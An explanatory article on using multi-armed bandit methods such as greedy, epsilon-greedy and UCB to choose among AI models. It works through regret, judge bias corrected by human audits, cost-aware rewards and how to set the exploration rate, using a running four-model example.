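# Exploration and exploitation in repeated choice among AI models: epsilon-greedy, its alternatives, and how many evaluations a choice needs

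## The problem of choosing repeatedly among models

The multi-armed bandit problem is the standard mathematical description of choosing repeatedly without knowing which option is best. The chooser has K options, each of which gives a random reward with an unknown average. In each round, the chooser picks one option, receives its reward, and does not see what the others would have given. The aim is to maximize the total reward over all rounds.

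The name "multi-armed bandit" comes from slot machines, known in American slang as "one-armed bandits". *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes a gambler who faces a row of these machines and must decide each time where to put the next coin. The options are therefore called "arms", even when they are medical treatments or advertisements on a web page. The gambler can *exploit* what is already known by playing the machine that has paid best so far, or *explore* by playing another. Exploring will probably earn less now, but it may reveal a better machine while there are still coins left to play.

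### Models as arms

Someone who runs a service on top of AI models faces the same problem. Each available model is an arm, each incoming request is a round, and the reward is a score for the answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. A round therefore yields one *evaluation*, meaning one scored answer from one model. Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026), in *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, start from this situation. Their user has a growing pool of language models to pick from, does not know what each is good at, and can find out only by using them. (Their feedback is a little richer than a single score: the user compares two models' answers to the same prompt and states a preference.)

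The basic version of the problem rests on assumptions that Slivkins (2019) spells out in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*. The first is that the chooser observes only the reward of the chosen arm. Some problems provide more feedback. An investor who buys one stock can still look up how every other stock did that day, which Slivkins calls full feedback. With AI models, full feedback requires sending every request to every model, so a choice among four models takes four calls for each answer used. Atalar, Zhang and Joe-Wong (2025), in *Neural Bandit Based Optimal LLM Selection for a Pipeline of Tasks*, rule that out as a routine practice because of the computation, money and delay involved.

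The second assumption is that each arm's rewards come independently from one fixed distribution. For AI models, this requires that the provider does not change the model behind a name, and that the mix of requests and the set-up around the model stay the same. Atalar and colleagues tested several models on predicting a diagnosis from medical reports. A version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned on medical records did best when the models read the reports directly, but a Llama model did best when another model summarized the reports first. An arm is thus a model together with its prompt, its inputs and any earlier processing, and changing any of these can change which arm is best.

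In the basic problem, the goal is to find the one model that is best on average over all requests. In a *contextual bandit*, the chooser sees some features of each request, such as its topic, before picking a model. The goal is then to find a policy that matches models to kinds of request, since a model that is excellent for one kind may be poor for another.

### A running example and the terms it needs

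Suppose four models, A, B, C and D, are available to answer 10,000 requests, one model per request. Each answer is either a success, with reward 1, or a failure, with reward 0. The table gives the true success rates, which the chooser does not know. The chooser sees only the successes and failures as they come in. Later sections use the same four models in their calculations.

| Model | True success rate | Gap to the best | Expected successes if used for all 10,000 requests | Regret if used for all 10,000 requests |
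|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0 | 8,200 | 0 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.04 | 7,800 | 400 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.12 | 7,000 | 1,200 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.22 | 6,000 | 2,200 |

A model's *mean reward*, written μ, is the average score it would reach over an unlimited number of requests. When each reward is either 0 or 1, μ is the model's success rate. A model's *gap*, written Δ, is the highest mean reward among the models minus its own.

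*Regret* is the expected reward lost, summed over rounds, by not always choosing the best model. Each use of B in place of A costs 0.04 successes on average, each use of C costs 0.12 and each use of D costs 0.22. If N(T) stands for the number of times the chooser has used a model after T rounds, and E for an expected value, then

R(T) = Δ_B · E[N_B(T)] + Δ_C · E[N_C(T)] + Δ_D · E[N_D(T)].

Regret is each model's gap multiplied by its expected number of uses, summed over all models. Picking a model at random for every request uses each about 2,500 times and gives a regret of 100 + 300 + 550 = 950. Any rule meant to learn which model is best should have a lower regret than this.

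Regret measures the quality of the choices and leaves out luck in the answers. Someone who always used A would have zero regret, but their number of successes would still vary from one batch of 10,000 requests to the next, typically by about 38 either way. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call this kind of regret pseudo-regret, to distinguish it from a stricter version that compares the chooser with whichever arm scored highest on the actual rewards. They prefer pseudo-regret for problems of this kind because random fluctuation alone generally keeps the stricter version from growing more slowly than the square root of the number of rounds, however good the choices are.

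The *leader* is the model with the highest average reward so far. It may not be the best model, and early on it often isn't. The *best-model share* is the fraction of rounds in which the chooser uses the best model, here A.

Two choosers can have similar regret but very different best-model shares. A chooser who uses A for 7,000 requests and each of the others for 1,000 has a share of 70% and a regret of 380. A chooser who uses B for every request has a share of zero and a regret of 400. Their rewards are nearly equal because B is almost as good as A and the first chooser sends 1,000 requests to D. The purpose of the choice determines whether it matters that the second chooser never found A.

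### Why following the leader can fail

The obvious rule, which computer scientists call *greedy*, is to try every model once and then always use whichever has the best results so far. A model receives no requests while it trails, so a misleadingly poor first result goes uncorrected.

Zhou, Li and Wang (2026) analyze greedy choice with success-or-failure rewards in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*. After one try each, every model has an average of 1 or 0. If at least one model succeeded, greedy never returns to a model that failed, because the failed model's average stays at 0 while any model with a success keeps an average above 0. In the running example, A fails its first request with probability 0.18, and the chance that B, C and D all fail theirs is 0.22 × 0.30 × 0.40, or about 2.6%. The chance that a single bad answer permanently excludes A is therefore 0.18 × (1 − 0.0264),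 or about 17.5%.

A can permanently lose the lead even if its first answer succeeds. If its second answer fails, its average drops to one half, and it will never lead again if another model's average always stays above one half. A model with success rate p above one half keeps its running average above one half forever with probability 2p − 1, a standard result on random walks. This probability is 0.64 for A, 0.56 for B, 0.40 for C and 0.20 for D. A's average therefore falls to one half or lower at some point with probability 0.36. Half of that is the first-answer failure already counted, and the other 0.18 covers runs in which A succeeds first but its average later falls to one half. At least one of the other three models stays above one half with probability 1 − 0.44 × 0.60 × 0.80, or about 0.79. These runs therefore add 0.18 × 0.79, or about 14 percentage points, to the chance that A permanently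 loses the lead.

Greedy therefore abandons the best model in at least 31% of runs, usually within its first few evaluations. Each such run loses at least about 400 successes over the 10,000 requests, and far more if greedy ends up choosing C or D.

Collecting more data through ordinary use does not help. Once greedy has settled on B, thousands more answers correctly confirm that B succeeds about 78% of the time. The error is in the estimate for A, which rests on one or two answers and never changes. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) proves that greedy can get stuck permanently in this way, in a setting where the chooser also knows something about how the arms' rewards are related. In the proof, the single early sample from each of the other arms is misleading, and the arm in use keeps giving rewards close to its true mean.

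How much this matters depends on the case. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives an example in which greedy misses the best arm with probability at least 1%, but has no regret after the first tries in 81% of runs. According to the same paper, having many arms also makes greedy explore somewhat, even though it has no separate exploration step. The running example is much less favorable to greedy. The first answers single out A only if A succeeds and the other three models fail, which happens in about 2% of runs. All four models succeed more than half the time, so one answer from each gives very little evidence about which is best, and the same is likely in any choice among several competent models.

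Zhou and colleagues nevertheless defend a corrected form of greedy for problems with a limited number of rounds. Their rule adds some imaginary tries and successes to every model's record, then uses the model with the highest score. Suppose each model starts with five imaginary successes in five imaginary tries. After one real failure, A's score is 5/6, or about 0.83. That is higher than the true success rates of B, C and D, so as greedy uses them their scores fall below A's, usually within a few dozen requests, and A gets its second evaluation. Stronger corrections make a permanent mistake exponentially less likely, but greedy then takes longer to drop the weak models. With any fixed correction, some chance of a permanent mistake remains, and the resulting loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Zhou and colleagues argue that over a short enough run, accepting this small chance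 can lose less than exploring forever, and in their experiments the tuned versions matched or beat several leading rules. They argue against needless exploration, but their argument doesn't support plain greedy with one try per model, except when the run is very short.

### Where the problem comes from

The problem is older than computing. According to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, William Thompson's original motivation in 1933 was clinical trials, where a doctor must choose the next patient's treatment while evidence is still coming in. The mathematician Herbert Robbins put the problem in its modern form in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952). He imagined tossing two coins of unknown bias and winning a dollar for every head. He stressed that the whole problem is deciding which coin to toss next, since there is no final verdict to reach about the coins.

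Robbins first examined the rule of keeping the same coin after a head and switching after a tail. In the long run, this rule loses at most about 17 cents per toss compared with always tossing the better coin, while picking a coin at random and sticking to it loses 50 cents in the worst case. The rule's advantage nearly disappears when the options are close and both good. For models A and B alone, Robbins's formula gives a loss of 0.018 successes per request, barely better than the 0.020 from alternating between them, because the last answer alone is not enough to distinguish an 82% success rate from 78%.

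Robbins's second rule picks the coin with the higher average over all its past tosses, except at certain tosses, fixed in advance, when it must pick a particular coin regardless of the averages. These forced tosses never stop, but they become so rare that their share of all tosses shrinks to zero. Robbins showed that the average loss per toss then also shrinks to zero, for any two coins. The forced tosses ensure that a coin with an unlucky start gets another chance, a guarantee that plain greedy lacks. Lai and Siegmund (2018) record in their memoir *Herbert Robbins* that the scheme became a prototype for a class of rules in control engineering. Epsilon-greedy, which tries a random model at a set rate, belongs to the same family.

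A loss per round that shrinks to zero can still add up to a large total. In 1985, in the paper that introduced upper confidence bounds, Tze Leung Lai and Robbins found that this total, called regret, can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds, and that no generally reliable rule can achieve a slower rate. Going from 10,000 requests to 100,000 raises the logarithm by only a quarter, while the loss from being stuck on the wrong model grows tenfold.

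## Deciding what to score and what the choice is for

A selection rule is designed to find the model with the highest average reward, whatever that reward measures, so someone choosing among models has to decide how to score an answer before running any rule. They also have to decide whether they want good answers throughout the selection or a reliable pick at the end, because the best rules for one aim are not the best for the other.

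### Ways to score an answer

The simplest reward is a right-or-wrong check, such as comparing an answer with a known solution or running a program against tests. Such checks are consistent and take little compute, but many requests have no single correct answer. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses exact matches for some tasks and GPT-4 ratings for more open-ended ones.

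User ratings come closer to what a service is for, but many users never leave one, and those who do may not be typical. A user who asks a question because they don't know the answer may also rate a confidently worded wrong answer highly.

A pairwise preference records which of two answers to the same request is better. To use it as a reward, the chooser must turn the comparisons into one number per model. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) counts a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and averages the results. This win rate depends on which opponents a model faces. If D is a weak model and B faces it more often than A does, B's win rate will be too high compared with A's, so the chooser should draw every model's opponents in the same way.

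The remaining option is to have another language model, a *judge*, grade the answers. Judges are cheap enough to grade everything, and good ones usually agree with people. *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect research-integrity norms under pressure, compared two judges with the majority view of three human annotators. GPT-5.5 agreed with the human majority in 90.8% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 91.5%. On a larger set of answers, the two judges agreed with each other in 96.3% of cases. If these rates hold for the same answers, both judges disagree with the human majority on at least 7% of them, so a second judge would catch few of the first one's mistakes.

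An error rate of 9% is more than twice the gap between models A and B, but it may do no harm if the errors shift every model's average by the same amount.

### Putting cost into the reward

The model with the best answers may not be worth its price. Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing*, go as far as to say that the most accurate model is rarely the right one to call, once price, delay and computation count. A *cost-aware reward* takes this into account by subtracting a weighted cost from the quality score:

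reward = quality − λ · cost.

Suppose A costs $0.02 per request and B costs $0.005. These prices are invented, and the success rates are those of the running example.

| Weight λ (per dollar) | Value of one success | Mean reward of A | Mean reward of B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cost ignored | 0.820 | 0.780 | A |
| 1 | $1.00 | 0.800 | 0.775 | A |
| 2.67 | $0.375 | 0.767 | 0.767 | tie |
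| 5 | $0.20 | 0.720 | 0.755 | B |

A weight of λ means that the chooser would pay up to 1/λ dollars for one more success. Per 100 requests, A produces four more successes than B and costs $1.50 more, or 37.5 cents for each extra success, so A is the better model only if a success is worth more than that. The weight also changes the gaps between the models. At λ = 5, B is the best model and each use of A adds 0.035 to the regret.

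Wei and colleagues use a version with two weights that add up to 1:

reward = w_q · quality − w_c · min(cost/τ, 1).

Dividing by τ puts cost on the same 0-to-1 scale as quality, and the cap prevents one very expensive answer from outweighing everything else. However, all costs above τ receive the same penalty, so with a low τ the score doesn't reflect price differences among expensive models. When Wei and colleagues raised the cost weight from 0.2 to 0.8, their system's average cost fell by about 80%, but its scores also fell, especially on two of the test sets.

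It is best to record quality and cost separately for every answer, so that the chooser can recompute each model's average under a new weighting of the two without running new evaluations.

### What a biased judge does to the ranking

Suppose a judge passes every good answer, but also passes 10% of A's failures and 40% of B's, perhaps because B's mistakes are more fluent. A's average grade is then 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.10, or 0.838, and B's is 0.78 + 0.22 × 0.40, or 0.868. B's average grade is 0.03 higher than A's, even though A's true success rate is 0.04 higher than B's.

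More evaluations make this worse, because the averages converge to the wrong values. With 100 grades for each model, A still comes out ahead by luck about 27% of the time. With 1,000 grades each, that falls to about 3%, and with 10,000 to about one in a billion. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluation by judges alone accounts for sampling uncertainty but ignores uncertainty about the judge. A narrow error bar around B's 0.868 therefore doesn't show that B is better.

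*Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that no method can reliably find the best model from the judge's grades alone if the judge's bias may differ from model to model. For any such method, there are two situations with identical grades but different best models. The method cannot tell them apart, so in at least one of them it picks the wrong model at least half the time. In the example above, the lenient judge would produce averages of 0.838 and 0.868, but so would a perfectly accurate judge if B really were better.

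Unequal bias is a realistic worry. Ao and colleagues cite earlier findings that judges favor answers in certain positions and answers they wrote themselves. The bias toward their own answers matters especially when the judge, or a closely related model, is among the models being compared.

### Correcting a judge with a few human checks

The remedy is to have people check a random sample of the judged answers and use the disagreements to correct the averages. Ao and colleagues estimate each model's mean reward as

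average judge grade + average of (human score − judge grade) / (probability of a check),

where the second average runs over all the model's answers and an unchecked answer counts as zero.

Suppose the judge grades 1,000 answers from B and passes 868. People check each answer with probability 10%, so they see about 87 of the passes and find that about 9 are failures. Each checked answer represents ten, so roughly 88 of the 868 passes are false. Subtracting them lowers B's estimate from 0.868 to 0.78. The same procedure lowers A's estimate from 0.838 to 0.82, which puts A ahead again.

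These are averages, and any single sample will be noisy. In this example, 1,000 judge grades and 100 human checks per model compare A and B about as precisely as 250 human checks per model would without a judge. The standard error of the difference is still about 0.036, nearly as large as the 0.04 gap between the models.

The chooser can save more by concentrating the checks where the judge is least reliable. Ao and colleagues showed that the best probability of checking an answer is proportional to the typical size of the disagreement between judge and human on that kind of answer. They also keep a minimum probability for every answer, because errors in an unchecked region would never be found. In their simulations, which used only synthetic data, targeted checks brought a 48% gain over evenly spread ones, and overall savings reached 70% to 90%. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*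 adds case studies of service systems and reports finding the best model in 40 of 40 trials with 90% lower audit costs.

Targeted checks require the weights in the formula. Suppose people check every answer from B that the judge failed, but only a tenth of those it passed. They check 132 failed answers and about 87 passed ones, and about 78 of the passed ones are real successes. The plain success rate among the checked answers is 78/219, or 36%, far below B's true 78%. Counting each checked pass ten times gives 780 successes in 1,000, which is correct. Ao and colleagues proved that the unweighted average can stay wrong however many answers people check. The chooser therefore needs to record, at the time, how likely each answer was to be checked.

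When humans check a random sample of the answers, a poor judge makes the evaluation more expensive but does not make it wrong. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested this in simulations with judges that were systematically biased, tended to make the same errors, or all failed together on about 8% of the cases. The conclusions remained valid in all three settings, and in separate runs that varied the share of answers checked by humans from 5% to 15%. A good judge reduced the number of human labels needed.

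How much a judge helps depends on how well its grades predict human ones. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives formulas that use this predictability to calculate how many human and judge ratings a study needs. It also warns against the common practice of measuring agreement once and then dropping human ratings, since high agreement does not establish that the judge and humans are rating the same thing. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), a corrected judge is more precise than human scoring alone only for certain combinations of the judge's error rates and the model's true success rate.

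People can also save effort by establishing the correct answer to a request. That one label can score all four models' answers to it, while a preference between A's answer and B's covers only that pair.

### Good answers now or a good pick at the end

After settling the reward, the chooser has to decide which rounds count. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) contrasts a medical trial with a test of cosmetics. In a trial for a severe disease, every patient who receives the worse treatment suffers for it, so the losses during the trial matter. A company testing several formulas for a skin cream cares mainly about the one it will sell.

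Regret, which adds up the losses over all rounds, suits the medical trial. The natural measure for the cream is the expected gap of the final pick, called *simple regret*. If a procedure ends by picking A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, its simple regret is 0.10 × 0.04, or 0.004. A stricter measure, used in *best-arm identification*, is the probability of picking any model other than the best. Unlike simple regret, it treats picking B as just as bad as picking D, even though B is nearly as good as A.

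Bubeck and colleagues proved that, in the long run, the lower the regret a rule guarantees on every problem, the larger the expected gap of its final pick must be on some problems. This holds however the chooser makes the final pick from the data. A rule with very low regret therefore does not guarantee the most reliable final pick, even though it uses the best model so often.

The reason is that a rule with very low regret seldom tests the rivals of its leader. The proof can be followed in the running example:

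1. Imagine a variant in which A and D always fail. B is then the best model, and a rule with low regret must use A and D very rarely. For the best such rules, the number of uses grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.
2. In the real example, A and D may happen to fail on every one of those few tries. The rule then receives the same results as in the variant, so it goes on neglecting them.
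3. A and D now both have records of nothing but failures, and the data give no reason to prefer A. A chooser who picked A anyway would pick D if the two models had each other's names. Across the two namings, the final pick is therefore wrong at least half the time.

The chance that A fails m times in a row is 0.18 to the power m. Under equal sampling, m grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, so the chance of being misled shrinks exponentially with T. Under a rule with the lowest possible regret, m grows only logarithmically with T, so the chance shrinks only as a power of T, such as 1/T or 1/T². Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi express the conflict as an inequality. The expected gap of the final pick is at least exp(−C · R(T)), where R(T) is the regret and C is a positive constant, so a smaller regret raises this lower bound.

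Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2021), in *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification*, found the same conflict when the number of rounds is fixed in advance. No algorithm can be optimal for both goals, but their algorithm has a setting that shifts the balance between them.

All this applies to large numbers of rounds, as Bubeck and colleagues note. With a moderate number, a low-regret rule can give the better final pick, especially when there are many options. Splitting 400 evaluations equally among 20 models gives each model 20, so most of the evaluations go to models that are clearly out of contention. A low-regret rule soon concentrates on the few serious candidates. In Bubeck and colleagues' simulations with 20 arms, the low-regret rule had a clear advantage, and equal sampling had still not caught up by the end of the runs.

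### Bounds on the final pick for epsilon-greedy and UCB

Tolpin and Shimony (2014), in *Doing Better Than UCT*, compared two well-known rules by the expected gap of the final pick. Their interest was in game-playing programs, which can simulate many moves but play only one. Epsilon-greedy uses the leader except for a fixed share of rounds, ε, in which it picks a model at random. An upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds to each model's average an allowance for uncertainty and uses the model with the highest total. For K models and T rounds, their limits on the expected gap are:

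- epsilon-greedy: the sum of Δ · (εT/K + 4√e/Δ²) · exp(−Δ²εT/(8K));
- UCB: twice the sum of Δ · T^(−αΔ²/8).

Each sum runs over the models other than the best, and α controls how much the UCB rule explores. The limit for UCB shrinks only polynomially with the number of rounds, while the limit for epsilon-greedy shrinks exponentially because each model receives at least εT/K requests on average.

Tolpin and Shimony add that a tighter bound for epsilon-greedy is lowest at ε = 1/2. In their fuller paper, *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (2012), ε is the probability of using the leader, and the other models share the rest equally, so ε = 1/2 sends half of the requests to the leader. With four models, that corresponds to an exploration rate, as defined above, of two thirds, because a random pick sometimes lands on the leader as well. The formula in the fuller paper is lowest at exactly 1/2 only for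 two models. For four, the minimum is at about 0.41, but the bound is only slightly lower there than at 1/2.

The leader should get more than an equal share because the final decision compares it with every rival, so an error in its average affects all the comparisons. The benefit grows with the number of models. With many models, the exponent in the bound is about twice that of equal sampling, but with four it is only 7% larger. Regret is also high. Even if A led throughout, sending half of 10,000 requests to the other three models would result in about 630 fewer successes.

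A chooser cannot use either formula to decide how many evaluations to run, because both give upper bounds and the true expected gap may be far smaller. For the running example with 10,000 requests and an exploration rate of 10%, the epsilon-greedy formula gives a bound of more than 160, although no model's gap exceeds 0.22. The bound does not fall below 0.22 until about 1.8 million requests. The UCB formula is no more informative. With α = 2, the number of rounds needed to halve B's term has more than 750 digits.

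Two upper bounds alone also can't show that one rule is better than another, because the looser bound may only reflect a weaker proof. Tolpin and Shimony note that UCB appears to beat equal sampling in experiments, despite having the worse bound. Bubeck and colleagues provide the missing evidence for long runs by proving that a rule whose regret grows only logarithmically cannot achieve an exponential rate on every problem. For shorter runs, the evidence has to come from experiments. Tolpin and Shimony ran a test with 32 arms and 10,000 random problems. At every number of samples, at least one of two rules, the half-greedy rule or a UCB rule modified to explore more, had a smaller expected gap than standard UCB.

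### Which goal fits which use

For live traffic with no planned end, low regret is the right goal. Every request comes from someone who needs a good answer, and the chooser never has to name a single best model. Picking the worse of A and B means only 4 fewer successes per 100 requests, so it isn't worth sending many users to weaker models to be certain which of the two is better.

A buyer making a one-off purchase needs a reliable final pick. If the trial uses stored requests, bad answers harm nobody and the only cost is running and scoring the models. The expected gap is usually the better measure here, since a buyer who picks B instead of A loses little per request. The more the chosen model will be used, the more careful the trial should be. Over a million later requests, choosing B would lose 40,000 successes, while dividing a 10,000-request trial equally among the four models would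 lose 950 even if the requests were live.

Many companies test models on live traffic for a while and then commit to one. Qin and Russo (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, add the losses during the test to those after it. They found that using the leading option somewhat less during the test can make the test much shorter with almost no increase in the total loss. Their theory assumes far more use after the test than during it, and it does not apply when the differences between the options are almost undetectable.

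Readers of a benchmark ranking will want to know how all the models compare, including whether the third-best model is really better than the fourth. A rule that stops testing both once they fall behind leaves that uncertain. It is sensible to start by evaluating every model equally often, then add evaluations for models with adjacent ranks whose scores are too close to separate.

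## Running epsilon-greedy and setting its exploration rate

Epsilon-greedy follows the greedy rule, except that on each request it has a small chance, the exploration rate ε, of picking a model at random. The rate determines how soon it retries a model that had unlucky early results and how many requests it sends to weaker models.

### The algorithm step by step

For each model, the chooser keeps a count of its evaluations and the average of its scores.

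1. Choose ε, and set every model's count and average to zero.
2. Send one request to each model and record the scores.
3. For the next request, draw a random number between 0 and 1.
4. If the number is below ε, pick one of the K models at random, each with probability 1/K. Otherwise use the leader. If several models tie for the lead, pick one of them at random.
5. Score the answer and add 1 to the chosen model's count.
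6. Update the chosen model's average and go back to step 3.

The update in step 6 is

new average = old average + (reward − old average) / n,

where n is the count including the new evaluation. Suppose B has 39 successes in 50 tries, an average of 0.78, and its next answer fails. The new average is 0.78 − 0.78/51, or 0.765, which is the same as 39/51. The chooser doesn't need to store the old scores to compute it, though they are worth keeping for later analysis.

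The tie rule in step 4 matters because ties are common with success-or-failure rewards. In the running example, all four models succeed on their first request in about 27% of runs. If the program breaks ties by taking the first model on its list, the order of the list determines which model leads.

The random pick in step 4 can be the leader, so epsilon-greedy uses the leader with probability 1 − ε + ε/K and each other model with probability ε/K.

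A rate of 0.1 is a common default. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses it with the running-average update above, and *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) uses it in all its epsilon-greedy experiments.

### What a fixed rate costs

Suppose the best model has taken the lead and keeps it. The rule then uses it on every request except the random picks that land on another model, so

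best-model share = 1 − ε + ε/K.

Each random pick loses the mean gap over all K models, counting the best model's own gap of zero, so

expected loss per request = ε · (sum of all gaps) / K.

In the running example, the mean gap is (0 + 0.04 + 0.12 + 0.22)/4, or 0.095. With ε = 0.1, the rule uses A for 92.5% of requests and averages 0.8105 successes per request instead of 0.82, a loss of about 95 successes per 10,000 requests. With ε = 0.01, it uses A for 99.25% of requests and loses about 9.5 successes per 10,000, but it tries each rival at random once in 400 requests instead of once in 40.

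The rare random picks matter when the wrong model leads. Epsilon-greedy corrects an overestimate quickly because the overestimated model takes the lead and gets most of the requests, which soon bring its estimate close to its true success rate. An underestimated model gets only random picks, so its estimate takes longer to correct.

Suppose B leads with an average that has settled at 0.78, and A has had one evaluation, a failure. If A's next four answers all succeed, its average rises to 0.80 and it takes the lead. The chance of this is 0.82 to the fourth power, or 45%. If any of the four fails, A needs at least nine evaluations after its first, counting those four, to take the lead.

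After its failure, A is 0.78 of a success short of matching B's average. Each further try closes this gap by 0.04 on average, the difference between the two true success rates. A typically passes B by about 0.12, so it must gain about 0.78 + 0.12 = 0.90, which takes an average of 0.90/0.04, or roughly 22 tries. The table converts this into requests.

| ε | Best-model share once A leads | Mean reward once A leads | Successes lost per 10,000 requests once A leads | Average requests before A overtakes B |
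|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.25% | 0.819 | 9.5 | 9,000 |
| 0.05 | 96.25% | 0.815 | 47.5 | 1,800 |
| 0.1 | 92.5% | 0.811 | 95 | 900 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.801 | 190 | 450 |

A lower rate thus eventually yields more successes per request, but it may take much longer to do so. After this bad start, if both waits last their average length, the rule with ε = 0.1 does better from request 900 to request 9,000. After that, the rule with ε = 0.01 does better per request, but it is about 247 successes behind and gains only 0.00855 successes per request, so its total doesn't catch up until about request 38,000.

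If A leads from the beginning, the lower rate is better throughout, but the chooser can't know in advance whether A will.

### The 10-armed testbed

The best-known demonstration of this crossover is the 10-armed testbed in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, a set of 2,000 random problems with ten arms each. Each arm's true mean reward comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each reward is that mean plus normal noise with variance 1. Sutton and Barto ran three rules for 1,000 steps on every problem: pure greedy (ε = 0), ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.1.

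Pure greedy improved slightly faster at first, then leveled off at a reward of about 1 per step, compared with a best possible reward of about 1.55. It found the best arm in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first samples of the best arm gave low rewards, and it never returned to that arm.

With ε = 0.1, the rule usually found the best arm earlier than with ε = 0.01, but it never used that arm on more than 91% of steps. This matches the ceiling given by the formula above, 1 − 0.1 + 0.1/10 = 0.91. With ε = 0.01 the ceiling is 99.1%, so in a long enough run the lower rate would overtake the higher one on both reward and best-arm share. In the testbed, the best arm is worth about 1.55 on average and an average arm is worth 0, so the long-run reward is about 0.9 × 1.55, or 1.40, with ε = 0.1 and 1.53 with ε = 0.01.

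The testbed is easier than most choices among good AI models. The best of its ten arms beats the second best by about 0.54 on average, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. In the running example, A beats B by only 0.04, with a standard deviation of about 0.4. The number of evaluations needed to tell two arms apart grows with the square of the ratio of noise to gap, so A and B need nearly 30 times as many as the top two arms in a typical testbed problem. An exploration rate that finds the testbed's best arm within 1,000 steps may be far too slow for choosing between A and B.

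### How the horizon and the noise move the best rate

With more requests to come, the chooser has more time to benefit from a low rate. After the bad start described above, the total loss over T requests is roughly

0.095 · ε · T + 0.04 · (1 − ε) · 90/ε.

The first term is the loss from the random picks. The second is the loss from using B until A overtakes it, which requires 22 random tries of A, or about 90/ε requests. The sum is smallest at a rate of about 6% for 10,000 requests and about 0.6% for a million. In this example, the best rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of requests.

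A chooser who doesn't know the gaps needs a rate that limits the loss whatever they are. Over T rounds, random picks cost at most εT, since no single pick can lose more than 1. They also give each model about εT/K evaluations, so its average is uncertain by something on the order of √(K log T/(εT)). The leader can be worse than the best model by about that much on every round. The two losses balance when

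ε is proportional to (K log T / T)^(1/3).

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) proves an upper bound on regret for an exploration rate of this order. Regret per round shrinks to zero as T grows, but the chooser must know T at the start, and more sophisticated rules guarantee less regret.

A paper on wireless signals provides a version with explicit constants. *Blind Beamforming for Intelligent Reflecting Surfaces* (2026) derives an upper bound on the regret of epsilon-greedy and minimizes it over ε. The best rate satisfies

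ε^(3/2) = (1 + ε) · √(2K log T / T).

For four models, this formula gives an exploration rate of about 22% over 10,000 requests and about 5% over a million. In the running example, random picks at 22% would lose about 211 successes per 10,000 requests, more than twice the loss at 10%. The formula minimizes a worst-case bound, so its exact values are unreliable for any one set of models. It is more useful for showing how much to lower the rate as requests increase. With a hundred times as many requests, the rate should be between four and five times lower.

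The best exploration rate is higher when rewards are noisier. Sutton and Barto note that if the testbed's rewards had a variance of 10 instead of 1, finding the best arm would take more exploration, and epsilon-greedy should beat greedy by a wider margin. With no noise, one try would reveal each arm's true value, and greedy might do best. When AI models are being compared, an inconsistent judge adds noise to the rewards, so the chooser needs more random picks to find the best model.

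The rate doesn't have to be exact. On the testbed, average reward over the first 1,000 steps was highest at an intermediate ε and stayed good over roughly a tenfold range of rates.

### Letting the rate fall

With a fixed rate, epsilon-greedy keeps exploring however much it has learned. Once A leads, exploring at ε = 0.1 loses another 95 successes in every 10,000 requests. Over a million requests, the total loss is about 9,500 successes, and D receives some 25,000 evaluations, far more than are needed to show that it is the weakest. Regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas under the best rules it grows logarithmically.

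The obvious fix is to lower ε as the evidence accumulates. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, set the rate at round n to

ε_n = min(1, cK / (d²n)),

where c is a constant and d is a lower bound on the smallest gap between the best model and any other. They proved that once the rate has started to fall, the probability of using any particular weaker model at round n is at most about c/(d²n), provided c is large enough, for example above 5. (The theorem as printed dates this from round cK/d, but the proof uses cK/d².) Adding up 1/n over the rounds gives a logarithm, so the regret grows only logarithmically. Unlike a limit on total regret, the theorem also shows that the choices keep getting better from round to round.

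A rate proportional to 1/n works because it gives each model roughly (c/d²) · log n random evaluations by round n. The chance that the averages put two models in the wrong order shrinks exponentially with the number of evaluations times the squared gap between them. The gap is at least d, so d² cancels, and the chance shrinks as a power of n. If c is large enough, it shrinks faster than the exploration rate, and random picks account for nearly all the remaining loss.

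However, the chooser must know something about the gaps before starting. In the running example, the smallest gap is 0.04. With c = 5, K = 4 and d = 0.04, cK/d² is 20/0.0016, or 12,500, so the rule picks at random for the first 12,500 requests. All 10,000 requests in the example would go to randomly chosen models, with a regret of 950. The rate then falls so slowly that the schedule makes more random picks in total than a fixed 10% rate until about request 610,000.

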